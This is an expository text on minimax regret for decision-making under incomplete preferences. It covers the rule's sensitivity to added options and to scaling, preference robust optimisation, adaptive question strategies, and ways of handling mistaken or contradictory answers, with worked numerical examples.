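Maximum regret is a guaranteed limit on the loss from choosing an option. A person who takes P loses at most 4 compared with the best available option, whichever compatible function is right. An option with a maximum regret of zero is best under every compatible function.

The analyst can also use the guarantee to decide when to stop asking questions. *RIGA* (2023), which combines this rule with a genetic algorithm, describes the standard procedure of asking until the minimax regret falls to a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the person ends up with their most preferred option.

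The bound holds for every function in the set, so it also limits the expected loss under any probabilities assigned to the functions. Boutilier and colleagues consider this useful because reasonable probabilities over the utility functions of a wide range of users are hard to obtain. They also report that some clients who used automated preference elicitation for procurement did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds were low, and asked for a guarantee.

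Anderson and Zachary tested minimax regret against the plain worst-case rule on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing the smallest worst-case cost and 0.329 when choosing the smallest maximum regret. Picking the option with the lowest average cost, the best possible rule here, would give 0.325. Minimax regret therefore achieved most of the possible improvement over the worst-case rule without using probabilities, though only in a very small and symmetrical problem.

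Critics often call the rule too cautious, since it guards against an adversary who picks the user's utility function to make the choice look as bad as possible. Boutilier and colleagues reply that this matters little when regret is also used to choose further questions, because the answers to a few well-chosen questions usually bring maximum regret close to zero. In the running example, P's maximum regret comes from weightings that put nearly everything on criterion 3. If the user agrees that criterion 3 deserves at most half the weight, P's maximum regret falls from 4 to 1, and P becomes the clear choice.

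This is a good reply if the person can keep answering, but it doesn't help someone who must choose now. It also assumes that the set represents the analyst's ignorance of the person's values. If those values really don't rank P and R, the regret of 4 is the strength of one of several considerations that the person has been unable to weigh against each other, rather than a loss that they might discover later.

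A low maximum regret also holds only for the options under consideration. Suppose the person says that R is better than P, which reduces R's maximum regret to zero. If a fifth option with scores (10, 5, 6) then becomes available, R's maximum regret rises to 1.6. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) therefore aims for a close estimate of each stakeholder's utility vector, which remains useful when the available policies change. Minimax regret can provide such an estimate only if the analyst computes it over all possible directions of preference instead of the policies on offer.

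### Adding an option can change the choice

Suppose the options are A = (0.4, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.3), and the two criterion weights are unknown. A can lose at most 0.2 and B at most 0.3, so the minimax regret rule picks A. Now add C = (0.8, 0.1). When criterion 1 has all the weight, C is the best option and A loses 0.4 to it. B can still lose at most 0.3, and C can lose 0.5, so the rule now picks B. Adding C reversed the order of A and B, even though C wasn't chosen and nobody's preferences between A and B changed.

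Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maximin doesn't have this problem, because an option's guaranteed value doesn't depend on what else is available.

Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the only best one in some scenario can always be made the minimax-regret choice by adding one more option. The added option does very well in that scenario, so every rival has a large regret there. It does badly in all the other scenarios, so nobody would choose it.

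However, this construction may require costs far outside the normal range. In the running example, adding another option scored out of ten could not make R the choice. P is always worth at least 5, so its regret could never exceed 5, while R can already be worth 6 less than P.

The problem is more serious when the people who propose options benefit from the result. Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret, which it called "least worst regret", to decide each year which network reinforcements to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that when planners choose between projects from different firms, a firm could influence the decision by submitting an artificial option. They suggest comparing each option with the median result in each scenario instead of the best, because one extreme result affects the median less.

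Pairwise comparisons can even form a cycle, as they do for the options (0, 3, 1), (1, 0, 3) and (3, 1, 0) with free weights. If only the first two are available, (0, 3, 1) is chosen, because its value can fall at most 2 below that of (1, 0, 3), while the value of (1, 0, 3) can fall 3 below that of (0, 3, 1). For the same reason, (1, 0, 3) is chosen over (3, 1, 0), and (3, 1, 0) over (0, 3, 1).

Changing the regret rule can't remove the dependence on which options are listed without introducing probabilities. Anderson and Zachary consider any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of an option's regrets. They prove that if a third option never affects how such a rule ranks the other two, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

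Defenders of minimax regret can point out that most irrelevant options don't affect the choice. The economist Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret from eight axioms. Under one of them, adding an option cannot change the choice if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. S is such an option in the running example, so removing it leaves the regrets of P, Q and R unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) shows that minimax regret therefore can't produce the decoy effect, in which a shop makes a product more attractive by placing a clearly inferior version beside it.

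A measure of loss can also reasonably depend on what the person could have had. If C is really available and the person cares only about criterion 1, they do lose 0.4 by taking A. This defence works for a buyer looking at everything on the market, but not for a planner whose list comes from interested parties.

### Changing the scale can change the choice

Rescaling a value function changes the regrets without changing the preferences it represents. If one function favours X by 6 and another favours Y by 2, X has the smaller maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule selects X. Multiplying the second function by 5 makes it favour Y by 10, and the rule then selects Y.

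Analysts normally prevent this by requiring the weights to add to 1, but the result then depends on how they scored the criteria. Suppose the analyst in the running example had scored criterion 1 out of five instead of ten. The options become P = (4.5, 2, 5), Q = (2.5, 7, 5), R = (1.5, 5, 9) and S = (3, 5, 4). The necessary and possible preferences stay the same, because new weights can offset the change of units. But the maximum regrets are now 4 for P, 4 for Q, 3 for R and 5 for S, so R wins.

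In an example from Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling*, a firm can make one of two versions of a product. Version α brings 20 points of reputation and €2 of profit per unit, and version β brings 44 points and €1. An earlier answer implies that a point is worth at most 25 cents. With profit in euros and weights that add to 1, the maximum regret is 4 for α and 1 for β. With profit in cents, it is about 19 for α and 100 for β, so the choice changes from β to α.

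One remedy is to express every loss in a unit that is meaningful to the firm. β has 24 more reputation points than α, worth at most €6 in total, but earns €1 less. Measured in money, choosing α could therefore lose the firm up to €5, and choosing β up to €1. These amounts are the same whether the analyst uses euros or cents. But if the firm measures losses in reputation points, choosing α can lose at most 20 points, while the possible loss from choosing β has no limit, because a euro might be worth any number of points. The firm has to decide which unit to hold fixed, because the statements in the compatible set don't determine it.

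Scaling each criterion by the range of the available options doesn't solve the problem either. Wilson notes that adding a very poor option can widen a range and so affect the choice, even though that option is never best. He suggests computing how much each maximum regret varies over all reasonable scalings, which at least shows whether a recommendation depends on the scaling.

Punkka and Salo (2014), in *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models*, show that many common decision rules have this defect when preferences are incomplete. They argue that recommendations shouldn't depend on a normalisation that contains no preference information, and propose comparing the options' ranges of possible ranks, which don't depend on the scale. But ranks don't measure how much a person loses by taking the second-best option, which regret was meant to measure. Boutilier and colleagues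 make the related point that without some information about strength of preference, it is impossible to tell how good a non-optimal choice is.

### Preference robust optimisation

Researchers in finance and operations research face the same disagreement when the options are gambles, such as ways of dividing money among investments. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, build a compatible set of utility functions, known in this field as an ambiguity set, from facts such as a preference for one lottery over another or an aversion to risk. Their basic rule is maximin applied to expected utility:

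choose x to maximise the minimum over u of E[u(outcome of x)]

where u ranges over the ambiguity set. The approach is known as preference robust optimisation, and *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces it back to earlier work by Maccheroni on when people choose in this way.

The ambiguity set extends the older idea of stochastic dominance. One gamble has first-order dominance over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every non-decreasing utility function. Second-order dominance requires this only for the non-decreasing functions that are also risk-averse. Both are necessary preferences for very large families of functions, so they leave many gambles unranked. Requiring the functions to agree with the person's own choices between gambles shrinks the family.

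An example shows how the rule differs from minimax regret. Someone can choose between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing. The analyst knows only that the person is risk-averse, and sets the utility of nothing at 0 and of £100 at 1. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5 under every compatible function, but the utility of £40 can range from 0.4, if the person is almost risk-neutral, to nearly 1.

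- Worst-case expected utility favours the gamble, by 0.5 to 0.4.
- Minimax regret favours the £40, which can lose at most 0.1, while the gamble can lose almost 0.5.

The rule recommends gambling to a risk-averse person because it guards against error about which utility function is correct, and the function least favourable to the £40 is the one with the least risk aversion.

Armbruster and Delage also give a version that uses certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the gamble. For an extremely risk-averse person, the gamble's certainty equivalent is close to nothing, so this version favours the £40. It also avoids the problem of scale, since rescaling a utility function doesn't change the certainty equivalents.

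Worst-case rules now cover more kinds of uncertainty. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) accounts for people who distort probabilities by building a joint set of value functions and distortion functions. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses robust optimisation to study how hospital decisions are affected by variation in the weights that language models supply.

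If the ambiguity set is large, the worst-case function may be so extreme that the decision is far too cautious. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) mentions worst-case regret as one way to reduce this caution. Asking more questions can also reduce it.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, combine the worst case with a representative function. They start from the analytic centre of the set, the point that maximises the product of its distances from the sides, and let the analyst limit how far from it the worst case may lie. This limit can differ between directions.

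In the running example, the analytic centre is the same point as the central weights. A simple version of the idea shrinks the triangle halfway towards that point, which raises the guaranteed values to 5.8 for P and 5.1 for Q and breaks their tie. P wins however much the triangle is shrunk, so the amount of caution doesn't affect the choice here. In a closer case it could, and the analyst would have to justify an amount that the person never gave.

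## Choosing which question to ask next

A decision rule can pick an option using any set of compatible value functions, but if the maximum regret is high, that option could be much worse than the best one available. If the person has time for another question, the analyst can try to reduce the regret before picking, and some questions reduce it much faster than others.

### The elicitation loop

The standard procedure is to ask questions until the minimax regret falls to a chosen tolerance. After each answer, Boutilier and colleagues remove the value functions that disagree with it and recompute the minimax regret.

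Each answer only removes value functions, so minimax regret cannot rise in this loop, but it can stay the same. Before the person has said anything about P, Q, R and S, the rule picks Q, which could lose at most 4. The statement "P is better than Q" removes five ninths of the weightings, but minimax regret is still 4 because P could lose that much to R.

The analyst now asks "P or R?" If the person answers "P", P is best under every remaining weighting, because it already beats Q and S. If they answer "R", R beats P and therefore also Q and S. Either answer brings the minimax regret to zero and ends the interview.

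The analyst still knows little about the weights after "P". The weight on criterion 1 can be anywhere from 0.37 to 1, on criterion 2 from 0 to 0.44, and on criterion 3 from 0 to 0.6. More questions could narrow these ranges but would not change the recommendation.

Adapting each question to the earlier answers also saves questions. S never ranks first, so two comparisons always settle the choice, P against Q and then the winner against R. A printed questionnaire would need all three comparisons among P, Q and R, because someone who prefers both Q and R to P has not said which of Q and R is better.

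### Comparisons and bounds

A comparison query asks the person to choose between two options, as in "P or R?" A bound query asks whether one number in the value function lies above a given level, for example whether criterion 3 deserves more than half the weight. If the person has already said that P is better than Q, answering "no" to this bound query reduces P's maximum regret to 1, as shown earlier, and answering "yes" reduces R's maximum regret to 1.

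People find such questions hard to answer directly, so Boutilier and colleagues recast them as choices between gambles. The person chooses between an option that scores (0, 0, 10) for certain and an even chance of (10, 10, 10) or (0, 0, 0). The sure option has a utility of 10w₃ and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, so anyone who prefers the gamble gives criterion 3 less than half the weight. This works only if the value function also reflects the person's attitude to risk.

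Bounds make the calculations easier than comparisons do. If every unknown number has its own lower and upper limit, the analyst can find a rival's largest possible lead by adding its largest lead on each term. Comparisons constrain several numbers jointly, so the analyst has to solve a larger optimisation problem.

Whole options are hard to compare when they have many attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) say in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* that people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at a time. Most of the questions in their paper are therefore local, meaning that each concerns only a few attributes, with everything else held equal.

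Their value functions are generalised additive, meaning they sum terms for small, possibly overlapping groups of attributes. A home buyer's function might have one term for the yard, fence and pool, and another for the yard and the distance to a park. When the buyer compares two combinations of yard, fence and pool, the question must state a fixed distance to the park, or the answer will mix the two terms. Answers about a single group also don't show how much that group matters relative to another. To learn that, the analyst needs the utilities of two complete options for each group.

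### Halving the largest gap

Each unknown number in the value function has a lower and an upper bound. In one strategy for bound queries, the analyst finds the number with the widest gap between its bounds and asks whether it lies above the midpoint, which guarantees that either answer halves the gap.

Boutilier and colleagues show that this brings minimax regret down to ε or less after n log₂(m/ε) questions. Here n is the number of unknown numbers. To get m, the analyst takes the widest starting gap within each term of the value function and adds these gaps up. No option's value can be uncertain by more than m. The proof has two parts:

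- **Minimax regret is never more than m.** Take the option with the highest possible value, and call that value H. No rival can be worth more than H, and this option is worth at least H − m, so choosing it loses at most m.
- **Every n questions halve m.** This is easiest to see when all the gaps start out equal, since n questions then halve each of them once. After kn questions, the regret is at most m/2ᵏ, which reaches ε when k = log₂(m/ε).

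The guarantee is weak in practice. With 100 unknown numbers, reducing the limit on regret to a tenth of its starting value takes about 330 questions. Regret can fall no faster than this in the worst case, where the gaps are equal and every combination of attributes is available. But real catalogues exclude many combinations. In the paper's car-rental problem, no luxury saloon has a four-cylinder engine, yet choosing questions by the gaps alone will still lead to questions about that combination.

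### The recommended option and its strongest rival

The current-solution strategy focuses on the two options that determine the minimax regret, which are the option the rule would recommend now and the rival that could beat it by the most. The analyst can ask the person to compare them. With bound queries, the analyst considers the numbers that determine the values of these two options and asks about the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

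Before the person has answered any questions, Q is the recommended option and could lose 4 to either P or R, so "P or Q?" is one of the two questions that the strategy allows. If the person answers that P is better than Q, the next question is "P or R?", as long as the analyst breaks the tie between P and Q in favour of P.

If the person prefers the recommended option, its regret against that rival drops to zero, and the minimax regret usually falls too. It would have fallen from 4 to 2 if the person had preferred Q to P. If the person prefers the rival, the answer may rule out many functions without reducing the minimax regret, as happened with the answer "P is better than Q".

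As long as the minimax regret is above zero, each possible answer to the comparison agrees with at least one compatible function, so the person cannot contradict an earlier answer. The interview never has to stop to resolve a contradiction, but the questions also never test whether an earlier answer was a mistake.

The optimistic-pessimistic strategy takes less computation. The analyst asks about the option with the highest possible value and the one with the highest guaranteed value. These are the maximax and maximin choices, so the analyst can find them without computing minimax regret.

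### Cutting through the middle of the set

Market researchers often want to know the weights themselves, because they are designing products that do not exist yet. Toubia and co-authors developed the polyhedral method for this purpose. It chooses two product profiles so that the boundary between the weights favouring one and the weights favouring the other passes through the analytic centre of the compatible set, roughly perpendicular to the set's longest axis. Either answer then removes about half of the set.

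In the running example, the boundary between Q and R passes exactly through the analytic centre. The table compares the question "Q or R?" with the other questions still open after the answer "P is better than Q".

| Question | Share of the weightings left | Minimax regret left |
|---|---|---|
| P or R? | 73% after "P", 27% after "R" | 0 after either answer |
| Q or R? | 56% after "Q", 44% after "R" | 0 after "Q", 2.67 after "R" |
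| R or S? | 47% after "R", 53% after "S" | 2.25 after "R", 0 after "S" |
| Q or S? | 62.5% after "Q", 37.5% after "S" | 3 after "Q", 0 after "S" |

The question "P or R?" divides the set of compatible value functions least evenly, but it is the only one certain to settle the choice. A question that divides the set evenly makes more sense when the options may change after the interview, as the policies in the heart-transplant study might.

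Cutting the set evenly each time doesn't guarantee that it shrinks to a point. If successive cuts are nearly parallel, they can leave a long, thin sliver that has almost no area but still contains very different weightings. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, note that nobody had established whether the older method always converges.

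Their own method chooses the cuts first. In each round, it finds the smallest ball that contains the set and makes one cut through the ball's centre for each dimension, so a triangle needs two. The cuts are at right angles to one another. The analyst then constructs a pair of profiles for each cut. For example, to learn whether criterion 1 has more than half the weight, the analyst can ask the person to compare (6, 4, 4) with (5, 5, 5). The difference in value is w₁ − w₂ − w₃, which is positive exactly when w₁ is above one half.

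Wei and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the set's diameter by at least a fixed proportion if the person makes no mistakes. In their tests with linear functions, the method converged about as fast as the older one, so its advantage there is the guarantee rather than speed.

The method also extends to the utility of money. The unknowns are then the increases in utility between fixed amounts, and the questions compare gambles. The gambles pay only these amounts, because the method approximates the person's utility function between them with straight lines, which could turn a true answer into a false constraint.

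People who distort probabilities are harder to question. If v is the value of a payoff and g(p) is the weight that the person gives to a probability p, a chance p of winning £80 is worth g(p)·v(80). Both factors are unknown, so an answer about this gamble may not give a linear constraint. The analyst can avoid this problem by setting v(100) = 1 and asking the person to choose between £40 for certain and a chance p of £100. The answer then compares v(40) with g(p), which gives a linear constraint. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* develops four types of question that keep the constraints linear. The analyst first learns how the person distorts probabilities and parts of the value function, then uses the distortions to ask about the whole value function.

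### Why the best shortlist is also the best question

An analyst who cares about the decision could rate each question by the highest minimax regret that any of its answers would leave. Lower scores are better, and "P or R?" scores 0 while "Q or R?" scores 2.67. For questions about gambles, Wang and Boutilier (2003) showed in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that a computer can find the best single question efficiently under several such measures. But with comparisons among many options, checking every possible question is slow because each answer requires its own minimax calculation.

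Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, found a shortcut through a different problem. Imagine that a system shows the person a shortlist of k options and lets them take their favourite. The maximum regret of a shortlist L is

the maximum over U of [the highest U(y) among all available options y − the highest U(x) among the options x in L]

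where U ranges over the compatible set. After "P is better than Q", the shortlist of P and R has no regret, because one of the two is best under every remaining weighting. No other pair has this property, and "P or R?" is also the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that this always happens. If a shortlist of k options has the lowest possible maximum regret, then asking the person to choose among those k options is an optimal question of that size, and the two scores are equal. The argument is short:

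1. A set of options scores at least as well as a question as it does as a shortlist. Whatever the person picks, the analyst can recommend that option, and may find a safer one.
2. Any question can be turned into a shortlist that scores at least as well as the question did. For each possible answer, the analyst takes the option that they would recommend next, and puts these options on the shortlist. The person can then take the recommendation that their own answer would have led to, or another option on the list that they like better.
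3. If a question scored better than the best shortlist, it could therefore be turned into a shortlist better than the best one, which is impossible.

The theorem compares questions and shortlists of the same size, and it assumes that people always pick their true favourite. It also covers only the next question. In the running example, the best opening question is "P or R?", which leaves a minimax regret of 2 after either answer, while "P or Q?" can leave 4. This difference matters if the person will answer only one question, but after two answers the choice is settled whichever of these openings was used.

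The options that make a good question do not always make a good shortlist. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five products scored on two features with unknown weights. The minimax-regret choice is the product scored (0.5, 0.3), whose maximum regret is 0.5.

| Pair of products | Maximum regret as a shortlist | Minimax regret after the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.68) and (1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
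| (0, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (0.5, 0.3) and (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The current-solution strategy selects the pair in the last row. Asking about that pair is nearly as good as asking the best question, but it would be a bad pair to offer to someone who might leave at any moment. An online shop that displays the first pair can show good products and learn about the customer at the same time. The customer can buy one of the two, or pick a favourite and continue.

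The second step of the proof also leads to a quick way to improve a question, called query iteration. The analyst starts with any set of options, replaces each one with the recommendation they would make if the person picked it, and repeats this until the set stops improving. Starting from "Q or R?" in the running example, the analyst would recommend P after "Q" and R after "R", so one round produces "P or R?".

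Query iteration can stop at a set that is not optimal, but it is much faster than an exact search. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) used a database of 506 options to time a probabilistic version that rates questions by their expected value. An exact search for the best question took two weeks, an exact search for the best shortlist took two days, and query iteration took 0.05 seconds.

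### Searching billions of configurations

All these strategies except the simplest need the minimax regret again and again, even for products with billions of versions. The car-rental problem that Boutilier and colleagues used has 26 attributes, such as size, manufacturer and luggage capacity, and 61,917,360,000 possible configurations. Minimax regret is the smallest number M for which some configuration x satisfies

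M ≥ R(x, y) for every rival y

where R(x, y) is the most that x could lose to y. This gives one constraint for each of the 62 billion rivals. Most of them are redundant, because few rivals are ever the worst case. Constraint generation finds the few that matter, using the search already described for products assembled from many parts. Here it keeps a list of rivals and adds the worst one in each round. The smallest maximum regret against the listed rivals is a lower limit on the minimax regret, because the list leaves out other rivals. The true maximum regret of the option that achieves it is an upper limit, because the analyst could simply recommend that option. The search ends when the two limits meet.

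When the person has answered comparison queries, each entry on the list is a rival together with a value function that favours it. After "P is better than Q", the analyst might start with R and the value function that puts all the weight on criterion 3. R loses nothing against itself, so the first round selects R with a regret of 0. R's true maximum regret is 6, against P when criterion 1 has all the weight, so P and that weighting become the second entry. With both entries on the list, P and Q tie for the lowest regret, at 4. This is also P's true maximum regret, so the search ends.

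The car-rental problem needed only 63 constraints and took 15 seconds on an ordinary PC of the time. A house-buying problem with about 48 million configurations needed seven constraints and took half a second. Boutilier and colleagues attribute these small numbers largely to the structure of the utility functions, which are sums of terms that each depend on only a few attributes. The numbers are not guaranteed to be small in general, and on random problems the computing time grew exponentially with the number of attributes.

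During an interview, the problem changes little from one question to the next, so the program can save time by starting with the list from the previous round. It can also stop early, because the first few constraints usually bring the lower limit close to the true minimax regret.

### How many questions the strategies need

Boutilier and colleagues compared the strategies on simulated users. For each user, they drew a random utility function within the starting bounds and used it to answer every bound query accurately. They averaged the results over 45 trials. In the car-rental problem, minimax regret started at about 18 per cent of the value of the best option. The current-solution strategy reduced it to under 2 per cent after 80 questions and to almost zero after 160. In the house-buying problem, the strategy reduced regret from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions.

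The optimistic-pessimistic strategy did almost as well. Halving the largest gap did much worse, despite its guarantee, because it asked about combinations that no product offers. On small problems with ten attributes, the researchers could test a much slower strategy, which calculates the average effect of every possible midpoint question before asking one. The two best of the faster strategies nearly matched it.

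In the car-rental problem, the current-solution strategy took 83 seconds to compute each question, which is too long for a conversation. When the researchers limited it to five seconds and used the best solution found by then, the questions were just as effective. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy took a tenth of a second.

These results are good evidence that questions should focus on options that could still be chosen, but weaker evidence about how long a real interview would take, since the simulated users never got tired or made mistakes. Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary purchase but consider it reasonable when the stakes are high. They also expect the current-solution strategy to work well with comparisons but did not test this.

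### Questions for real people

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested regret-based elicitation with real users rather than in simulations. Forty users searched for rental housing with UTPREF, a system for students that keeps a set of generalised additive functions and recommends homes by minimax regret. The study examined how well regret-based questions find the best or nearly best home, whether users understand and accept minimax regret as a reason for a recommendation, and whether questions with an exact meaning in decision theory produce more accurate models. The last of these matters because exact questions demand a lot of the user, who may have to imagine several other attributes at stated levels before comparing anything.

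Catalogues with a hundred or more attributes raise a further difficulty, because nobody can look at a whole option at once. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, assume that each person cares about at most five attributes and look for those first. Their method has three phases:

1. It divides the attributes into blocks of up to seven and shows the person two options described only by the attributes in one block. The person picks one or says that none of these attributes matters, in which case the method discards the block. With 100 attributes, this takes 15 questions.
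2. It splits the surviving blocks into smaller and smaller groups until it has isolated the attributes that matter. This takes about 11 more questions on average.
3. It asks for ordinary comparisons on those attributes until one option is certain to be the favourite.

In simulations with 100 attributes, of which two to five mattered, the method found the favourite after 29 to 42 questions. UtilityApprox, an older method, needed about 1,100. However, Liao and colleagues let UtilityApprox stop only when the ranges of all the weights added up to less than a billionth, far more precision than choosing a favourite normally requires.

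The saving depends on the assumption that few attributes matter. To check this, Liao and colleagues asked 30 people which attributes they considered when comparing cars, houses and basketball players. In each case, more than 80 per cent named five or fewer. The same people then tried the new method and a rival method, in which users select the relevant attributes at the start, on cars with 57 attributes. Eighteen preferred the new method's recommendation, eight preferred the rival's, and four found them comparable. On average, participants also rated the new method's way of asking questions slightly higher, at 7.10 against 6.37.

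But people may not name every attribute that would affect their choice. A mistaken reply can also have a large effect, because "none of these matters" sets as many as seven weights to exactly zero. If the two cars on the screen are equally safe, a person might give this reply even though they would never buy a dangerous car. Morton's objection to asking "How important is cost?" also applies here.

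A strategy based on the largest possible regret also tends to pick options that are good in very different ways, and these can be the hardest to compare. The analyst's best question, "P or R?", is the one that the person with incomplete values could not answer. For users who say "I don't know" because they are nearly indifferent, Boutilier and colleagues suggest constraining the two utilities to be close. If the analyst limits the difference between P and R to half a point, the maximum regret of P falls from 4 to 0.5, and the loop may well stop there. But for someone whose values do not rank P and R, that reduction comes entirely from the analyst's constraint. The analyst can therefore try the small-improvement test before adding the constraint and, if the person still can't choose, leave the regret at 4 and tell them that the choice between P and R remains open.

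## Mistaken answers and probabilities over value functions

Every question strategy described so far permanently removes a value function if one answer disagrees with it. This is safe only if all the answers are right, but people misread questions, get tired and change their minds. A wrong answer that contradicts the others leaves the compatible set empty, which an analyst can see. A wrong answer that fits the others is a harder problem, because the set looks normal but no longer contains the person's true value function.

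### When answers contradict each other

Suppose a person's true weights are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). R is then worth 7.4, P 5.5, Q 5.2 and S 4.5. The person correctly says that P is better than Q, but when the analyst asks "P or R?", they answer "P" by mistake.

Later the analyst asks them to compare X, scored (0, 0, 8), with Y, scored (5, 5, 5), and they correctly choose X. X is worth 8w₃ and Y is worth 5 whatever the weights, so this answer requires w₃ to be above 0.625. But P can be worth more than R only if w₃ is below 0.6, so no set of weights fits both answers.

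An empty set doesn't reveal its own cause. Greco and colleagues mention mistakes, unstable preferences, criteria that the analyst has left out, and values that no additive function can represent. If the person wants to remove the contradiction, the analyst can look for the smallest number of statements to drop. Each statement "a is better than b" gets a switch v_ab that is 0 or 1, and a mixed-integer programme minimises the sum of the switches subject to

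U(a) − U(b) + M·v_ab ≥ ε for every statement

M is a large number, as in the programmes for ranks, so setting a switch to 1 cancels its statement. The smallest sum in the example is 1.

Several groups of statements can tie for smallest. To find the others, the analyst adds a constraint that forbids the group already found and solves the programme again, until no group of that size is left. Here there are two such groups: dropping "X over Y" leaves only weightings that rank P first, while dropping "P over R" leaves only weightings that rank R first. In both cases the recommendation has a maximum regret of zero, and an analyst who ran the programme only once would miss the other repair. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2024), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, advise showing the person more than one group, so that they can drop the statements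 they are less convinced of.

Salo and Hämäläinen object that an automatic search may remove the statements the person feels surest about. Suppose the person had also said, with some hesitation, that Q is better than R, which requires w₃ to be below a third. "X over Y" now contradicts two statements, so the programme drops only that statement, even if it was the only answer the person was certain of. Two mistakes with a common cause can therefore lead the programme to drop a correct answer. Salo and Hämäläinen add that withdrawing statements can damage trust in the whole analysis, because it suggests that some inputs were wrong without showing that the rest are any better.

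Displaying the implied bounds before each answer would prevent the contradiction but leave the mistake uncorrected. After the mistaken answer to "P or R?", the person would see the bound w₃ ≤ 0.6 and might change later answers that would otherwise have been correct to fit it.

The analyst can also accept the contradiction. Greco and colleagues reintroduce the error terms of UTA, find the smallest total error F* that makes the constraints consistent, and keep every value function whose total error is at most F* + δ. In the example, F* is 0.2 and occurs at the weights (0.4, 0, 0.6), where P and R have equal values and X's value is 0.2 below Y's. If the analyst sets δ to 1, w₃ can range from 0.5 to 0.7. P's value is then 1 above R's at one end of this range and 1 below it at the other, so each has a maximum regret of 1.

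This describes the person's answers better than either repair, because it leaves the order of P and R open. But the answers don't determine δ. The true weights have a total error of 1.9, so they return to the set only if the analyst happens to allow that much error. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* similarly leaves the analyst to choose how far a function may depart from the best fit.

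### A wrong answer that nobody notices

If the analyst had not asked about X and Y, the interview would have ended with the mistaken answer "P over R". P is best under every weighting that fits "P over Q" and "P over R", so its maximum regret is zero. The person would then have taken P and lost 1.9 compared with R. The regret calculation is correct for the weightings in the set, but the mistaken answer excluded the person's own weighting.

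More comparisons among the same options would not have exposed the mistake. If the person compared the remaining pairs and answered truthfully each time, all six answers, including the mistaken one, would be consistent with the order P, R, Q, S, which the weights (0.42, 0, 0.58) reproduce exactly.

The current-solution strategy never tests earlier answers, so to catch a mistake, the analyst has to add some questions whose answers the set already implies. "X or Y?" was such a question, because after "P over R", every compatible weighting ranked Y above X. The question could teach the analyst something new about the weights only if the person had made a mistake.

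### Keeping doubtful functions in play

Another remedy is to record how sure the person is of each answer and compute nested sets of compatible value functions, as Greco and colleagues did for the chief executive's candidates. If the person is sure that P is better than Q but less sure that P is better than R, the analyst can report that P's maximum regret is 4 using only the first answer and zero using both.

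Each necessary preference gets the highest confidence level at which it holds. If no value function is compatible with all the statements, the analyst stops at the last level where one still exists. The least certain statements are therefore dropped first. This answers Salo and Hämäläinen's objection, provided that people are less confident when they are wrong, because a mistake made with high confidence still has its full effect on the results.

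Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, use possibility theory to attach numbers to the nested sets, giving each value function a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence α leaves the functions that agree with it at 1 and lowers the others to 1 − α instead of deleting them. The person or the analyst can supply α.

Suppose the analyst treats "P over Q" as certain and gives "P over R" a confidence of 0.7. Weightings that favour P keep a possibility of 1, and those that favour R fall to 0.3. The method then averages P's maximum regret over the two nested sets:

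extended regret of P = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

P is still the recommendation, but its regret is no longer zero, so the interview continues. The next question compares P with the rival that accounts for this regret, so the analyst asks "P or R?" again. If the person now answers "R" with the same confidence, no weighting has a possibility above 0.3. The shortfall of 0.7 from full possibility measures the inconsistency. The analyst can tell from it that there is a conflict, but not which answer is wrong. The shortfall also grows when the person's values lie outside the assumed family.

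If the person says "P" a second time, the result depends on how the analyst combines the degrees. Multiplying them lowers the possibility of the weightings that favour R to 0.09 and the extended regret to 0.36. Taking the smaller degree leaves the regret at 1.2 however often the person repeats the answer. Multiplication treats the two replies as independent evidence, which is doubtful when the person can remember the first.

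Adam and Destercke prove that extended regret is never lower than ordinary maximum regret for the same answers, and that it cannot rise while the answers remain consistent. They acknowledge that it is no longer an upper bound on the true loss once the person makes a mistake. In the example, extended regret is 1.2 and the true loss is 1.9.

They tested the method on 200 simulated problems, each with 30 options and four criteria scored from 0 to 1. The simulated user answered correctly 70 per cent of the time and picked an answer at random otherwise, so about 15 per cent of the answers were wrong. Each interview ended after 15 questions, at the first contradiction, or when the extended regret reached zero.

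| Confidence given to every answer | Average true loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary minimax regret) | 0.105 | 0.082–0.127 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063–0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030–0.058 |
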